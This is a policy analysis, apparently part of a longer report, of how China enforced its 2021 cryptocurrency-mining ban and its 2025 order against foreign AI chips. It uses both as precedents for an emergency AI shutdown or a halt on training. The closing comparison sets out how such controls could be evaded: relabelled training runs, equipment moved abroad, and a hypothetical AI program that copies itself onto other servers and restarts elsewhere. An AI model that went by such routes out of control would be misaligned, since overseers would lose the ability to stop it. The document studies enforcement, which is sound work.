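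## How state bodies carried out earlier orders on mining and foreign chips

In 2021 the Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining nationwide, and in late 2025 regulators told some state-funded data centers to remove foreign AI chips. Both orders covered machines that state bodies owned or paid for. The mining ban is the closer precedent for a shutdown, since officials had to find the machines, switch them off and keep them off.

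Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it earns new bitcoins. Analysts measure the combined speed of these machines, called the hashrate, in exahashes (10^18 guesses) a second, or EH/s. EH/s can't be converted to EFLOPS, because a machine built for Bitcoin can do nothing else. In 2021, miners of some other currencies, such as Ether, used graphics chips (GPUs), which can also run AI.

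### The 2021 ban

A State Council committee announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and more provinces began to act within weeks. Officials in Sichuan identified 26 suspected projects in June and planned to close those they confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of the year. The news site Huanqiu reported that the closures would in theory save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 750 megawatts, or roughly 17 megawatts per project. For comparison, the figure for China Mobile's data center building B02 in Wuhu is 21 megawatts.

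NDRC and ten other bodies did not issue the formal national notice until September. It banned new mining projects immediately and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Provinces had overall responsibility, and cities and counties did the work. Power companies could no longer supply miners, according to the central government's website, gov.cn. Beijing also began to consider the ban on new projects when judging local governments' energy saving, which gave local leaders a personal reason to enforce it.

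During the phase-out, mines had to pay an extra 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia raised the surcharge to 1 yuan and Sichuan to 2, while businesses there typically paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan for power. Courts refused to enforce mining contracts. In one Beijing case, a company sought 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after repeated power failures at the center that housed its machines, and the court dismissed the claim. A data center that cut off a miner therefore had little to fear from a lawsuit, but one that shuts off AI servers today has no such assurance.

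Many mines had called themselves cloud or blockchain data centers to get tax breaks and cheap power, so officials also had to check ordinary data centers. On June 7, 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning commission told every data center operator in Shanghai to check whether it or its users were mining and to stop any mining it found. Operators had until June 25 to sign a pledge. Those that broke it faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

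This part of the campaign looks most like an order to a carrier with private tenants. It made site operators responsible for what their customers ran and relied on them to inspect themselves, although they usually can't see the programs customers run in rented halls.

### How regulators found the miners

Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the rewards. The machines must stay connected to the pool's servers. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) explains that investigators could use these connections to trace a miner's location and then its electricity account. NDRC also asked local officials to look for abnormal power use.

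The two methods suit different targets. A large mine is easy to spot on an electricity bill, but a few machines in an office are not. In Jiangsu, the 4,502 addresses that the telecom regulator linked to mining used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01 percent of the province's electricity. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, about what one mining machine draws. The regulator could hardly have found these addresses from power data alone.

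The miners were identifiable by the destination of their traffic, because its volume was too small to stand out. Huanqiu gives their total traffic to mining pools as 136.77 "兆" a second, presumably megabits. That would be about 30 kilobits a second per address, less than an ordinary digital phone call.

Miners can get around a list of known pools by using an unlisted one, so some network operators also check the format of the messages. *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, describes a system that inspects data packets as they leave a university campus network. In real time, it compares the packets with the patterns of known mining software, blocks the matches and locates the computer that sent them. Miners can still hide by using a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and makes it seem to come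 from somewhere else.

### Mining inside state bodies

About 21 percent of the Jiangsu addresses, or about 945, belonged to public institutions. Neighboring Zhejiang screened a similar number, 4,699, but linked only 184, about 4 percent, to 77 public bodies. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) lists party and government agencies, state-owned enterprises, universities and research institutes among the targets of Zhejiang's investigation. Public bodies in Jiangsu probably did not mine five times as much as those in Zhejiang. The provinces may have defined public institutions differently, or Zhejiang may have been able to trace fewer addresses to their users.

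Zhejiang's results are more detailed. An article by the Communist Party's discipline commission, as summarized by the cryptocurrency news site Forkast, counted 78 bodies and 183 addresses. The province identified the addresses in July 2021. In September, four joint teams made surprise visits to 20 of the bodies and found that 14 had mined on purpose. The Block's photographs from the visits show stacks of GPUs in what look like offices.

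Across the whole investigation, officials concluded that 34 bodies had mined deliberately and 32 had infected computers, while a dozen fell into neither group. Infected computers run mining software that an outsider has secretly installed, and the outsider collects the proceeds while the owner pays for the electricity. Deliberate mining made up 70 percent of the cases in the 20 visits but only about half of all classified cases. Bodies that explained their own cases without a visit may have preferred to blame a virus.

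Unlike people who mine deliberately, the owner of an infected machine wants the mining software gone and will help as soon as someone reports it. In Zhejiang, 32 public bodies had been running the banned software without knowing it. A guide from Guangdong University of Technology tells users to disconnect an infected computer at once so that the software can't spread, and it calls disguised programs the hardest part of the cleanup. An AI system that had copied itself onto other people's servers would raise the same difficulty.

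Officials in Zhejiang stopped 68 machines that had been mining 12 kinds of cryptocurrency and penalized 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state-owned entities or party agencies. Since 34 bodies were mining deliberately and there were 68 machines in all, the typical case was probably one or two employees with a little equipment and free electricity rather than a company strategy. Managers of the state-owned premises either hadn't noticed or hadn't objected.

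Beijing then focused on the state sector. According to a guide for universities in Guangdong, NDRC told provinces at a video meeting on November 10, 2021, to take responsibility for their own territory and to punish mining in state bodies' machine rooms. Six days later, NDRC spokesperson Meng Wei announced closer checks on state-owned companies and on schools, hospitals and other institutions with subsidized power. *China already banned crypto mining. Now it's cracking down on any holdouts* (McGregor, 2021) reports that violators would pay more for electricity.

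The most senior person punished that month was Xiao Yi, vice chairman of a political advisory body in Jiangxi province. The party expelled him for several offenses, including using his power to bring in and support mining companies. A carrier's branch manager would take this as a warning. The discipline commission was still watching for mining in March 2022, after investigators had found that employees of state-owned enterprises were involved, according to Global Times' *China's top anti-corruption agency to keep close watch on virtual currency mining* (2022).

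State ownership helped officials punish mining more than it helped them discover it. The discipline commission could end an official's career over a few mining machines, but it had no similar power over private miners. Officials found mining at state bodies through the same network data they used to find other miners.

### How much mining came back

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's measured share of world Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 percent in September. The share was about 21 percent around the end of the year; *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) dates that figure to December, while the Centre's series runs to January 2022. China was again the second-largest mining country, after the United States.

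| Period | China's share of world hashrate | Hashrate (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.05% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Hashrate Index |

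The Centre thinks it likely that many miners never stopped and had only hidden their location. It gets its location data from a few mining pools that together handle 32 to 38 percent of world hashrate, and a miner using a VPN appears on the map wherever the VPN's server is. Germany and Ireland have long had suspiciously large shares for countries with no known mining industry. The Centre also doubts that anyone could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s within a month. More probably, miners used foreign servers during the first scare and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Nearby servers are more profitable because network delays can make a miner lose its reward.

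The Centre's own numbers support this. Its shares and hashrates for the United States and China imply that the world total rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 in September, an increase of 16, while China's measured hashrate rose by 30.5. Unless miners elsewhere switched off a lot of equipment that month, nearly half of China's apparent comeback was hashrate that the map had previously shown in other countries.

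A VPN can hide where a machine is, but it doesn't change how much the machine adds to the world's total hashrate, which fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021. By December the total was 194 EH/s, which the Centre describes as almost back to the level before the ban. Daily estimates are noisy, but a drop to less than a third of the usual level means that a great many machines shut down. Many later restarted abroad, and US hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August.

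Other counts from the time also indicate that the crackdown was incomplete. The security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, according to Forkast, though these presumably include infected computers. According to Chinese state media cited by McGregor, about a tenth of the cryptocurrency businesses in China before the ban were still operating there.

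The latest estimate, from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), puts China third in the world in the third quarter of 2026, with 12.2 percent of hashrate. The figure isn't directly comparable with Cambridge's, because Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the software installed on them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Miners who hide their location with a VPN are less likely to distort this estimate, but weighting the sources involves judgment. The research firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15 to 20 percent in November 2025, when Hashrate Index put it at about 14 percent.

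Sales of mining machines are another way to check how well the mining ban was enforced. Canaan, a large maker of the machines, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025). Some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, and Canaan partly credits American tariffs for the shift. Making and selling the machines remains legal in China, so the ban never cut off the supply of new ones.

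Money and cheap power explain much of mining's return. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region has electricity it can't send elsewhere. A source at a machine maker also attributed the return to local governments that had built too many data centers and had spare computing power. If that is right, some of the half-empty local centers that had worried Beijing became useful to an industry it had banned, much as the fragmentation view would predict.

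Enforcement has nonetheless continued. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumors that autumn of raids on mines in Xinjiang, but could not confirm them. In December 2025, about 400,000 machines there went offline, according to Philpot's first-quarter update. If each drew 2 or 3 kilowatts, as such machines commonly do, they used around a gigawatt in total, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the power used by Huawei's four densely cooled buildings in Horinger. The machines had still been running more than four years after the ban.

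Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, China's estimated hashrate fell by 21 percent. The world total fell by about 9 percent, mainly because the price of bitcoin had halved. The larger fall in China suggests that the raids also had an effect. After five years of enforcing its ban, China still had roughly an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining.

### The order to remove foreign chips

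In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, which carries the full story, cites two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

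The sources didn't identify the regulators behind the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Reuters' review of government tenders found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021, and most Chinese data centers had received some, so the order's potential reach was large. It applied based on state funding rather than ownership, so it could bind a private company that had accepted a subsidy.

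The strictest rule applied to projects less than 30 percent complete, where it was easiest to follow. A project at an early stage has few chips to remove and no customers, while a nearly finished one may have thousands of cards in place and tenants waiting. Longgang's cluster in Guizhou, which was probably designed around Nvidia cards, would have been a candidate for individual review once most of its servers were installed. Completion can be measured by money spent, floors built or racks filled, so a project could be at 28 percent by one measure and 35 by another. Some owners may have been tempted to choose the measure that put them above 30 percent.

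The most direct evidence of compliance comes from the first weeks, when some projects stopped before breaking ground. One was in a northwestern province, where a private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. This suggests that regulators could halt a private project through its funding. It is weaker evidence that they could get installed chips removed, because these sites had none yet.

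Later events, such as DeepSeek's reported choice of Huawei chips for its Inner Mongolia cluster, are consistent with compliance, but they could also result from export controls and subsidies, which push buyers toward Chinese chips too. Nvidia said its share of China's AI chip market had already fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero by the time of the order, so falling sales would prove little about the order's effect. The draft national data center plan would require at least 80 percent Chinese technology, which suggests that officials still expected some foreign technology in new state-backed sites.

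Officials have better ways to check than outsiders do. In Xiamen, for example, an inspector could compare the cards in each center's racks with the list the center sends the city.

### Comparing the orders with an AI shutdown

An emergency shutdown of one dangerous program and a long halt on training large models would resemble these precedents in different ways.

| | Mining ban | Foreign-chip order | Emergency AI shutdown | Long halt on training |
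|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Weeks to months | Weeks, with longer reviews for later-stage projects | Hours | Weeks to prepare, then months or years |
| What officials look for | Contact with mining pools, unusual power use | Foreign cards in racks and purchase records | One program among many | Large chip clusters and what they are running |
| Reason to evade | Direct income from every machine | Better chips and money already spent | Low for most owners, high for whoever controls the program | Lost business and a chance to get ahead of competitors |
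| What must stay off | Every mining machine | Foreign chips at the covered sites | Every copy of the program | Large training runs, while other work continues |

Neither order tested whether officials can act within hours. In Zhejiang, about two months passed between the screening of addresses in July and the visits in September. Unplugging 68 machines can't have taken long, so nearly all of that time must have gone into tracing users and organizing inspections. An authority with a current list of sites, tenants and contacts could skip much of that work. Without a list, an authority that had to act overnight would need to do the work far faster than Zhejiang, a fairly capable province, did.

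Switching off a mine is also simpler. Ethan Vera, chief operating officer of Luxor, the mining services company behind Hashrate Index, told Philpot that miners can shut down instantly when electricity is short, and that AI sites can't yet do this. Luxor has a commercial interest in presenting miners favorably, but he has a point. A mining machine loses only the income from the time it is off. Services such as hospital records don't depend on it, so officials could cut the power to a whole mine without first checking who else used the site.

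AI hardware is easier to find than mining hardware, at least at large scale. Miners need cheap power but little internet bandwidth, so they can operate beside a remote power plant. A cluster of 10,000 AI cards needs heavy cooling and fast internal networks, and Cottier and Bye were able to measure Huawei's campus from satellite images. The carriers and hubs also have records of their buildings, which nobody had for the mines in Xinjiang.

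The program is much harder to find than the hardware it runs on. A running Bitcoin machine was proof of a violation because it has no other use, but AI servers are legal, and a banned training run looks from outside like a permitted one. A run inside one building also doesn't need to connect to anything like a mining pool, so the method that exposed thousands of miners in Jiangsu would miss it. That method would work better against a model that serves users or attacks other computers. The GPUs in Zhejiang's offices are a closer comparison than the Bitcoin farms, since their owners could have claimed to be using them for research.

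The mining ban is probably the better guide to how people would behave in a long halt. By mid-2026, a miner earned a little over $30 a day for each petahash (10^15 guesses) a second. At that rate, China's 115,000 petahashes a second would bring in around $3.7 million a day, or $1.3 billion a year, before electricity costs. That was enough to sustain an illegal industry across Xinjiang, even though the region is closely policed. China Telecom alone earned more than $1.3 billion from AI and intelligent computing in 2025, so a year without large training runs would put far more money at risk.

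AI companies could not hide as easily as miners. A miner can sell bitcoins without revealing where they came from, but a company that secretly trained a better model would want to offer it to customers, and regulators could then ask how it was made. A large training run also needs hundreds of engineers and technicians over time, any of whom might report it. Companies would be most tempted to relabel a run as something permitted, as mines did when they registered as cloud data centers.

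The mining campaign was weakest at keeping machines off. Officials closed the mines but left most of the equipment with private owners, who shipped it abroad or waited and plugged it in again. The chip order has a similar gap, because a card removed from a state-funded site could run the same programs at an unsubsidized private site. Programs are easier to move than mining equipment or chips. The mining industry took about six months to restore the world's hashrate after the ban, largely by moving equipment between countries, while someone with a copy of a model's files and an account at another data center could restart the model the same day.
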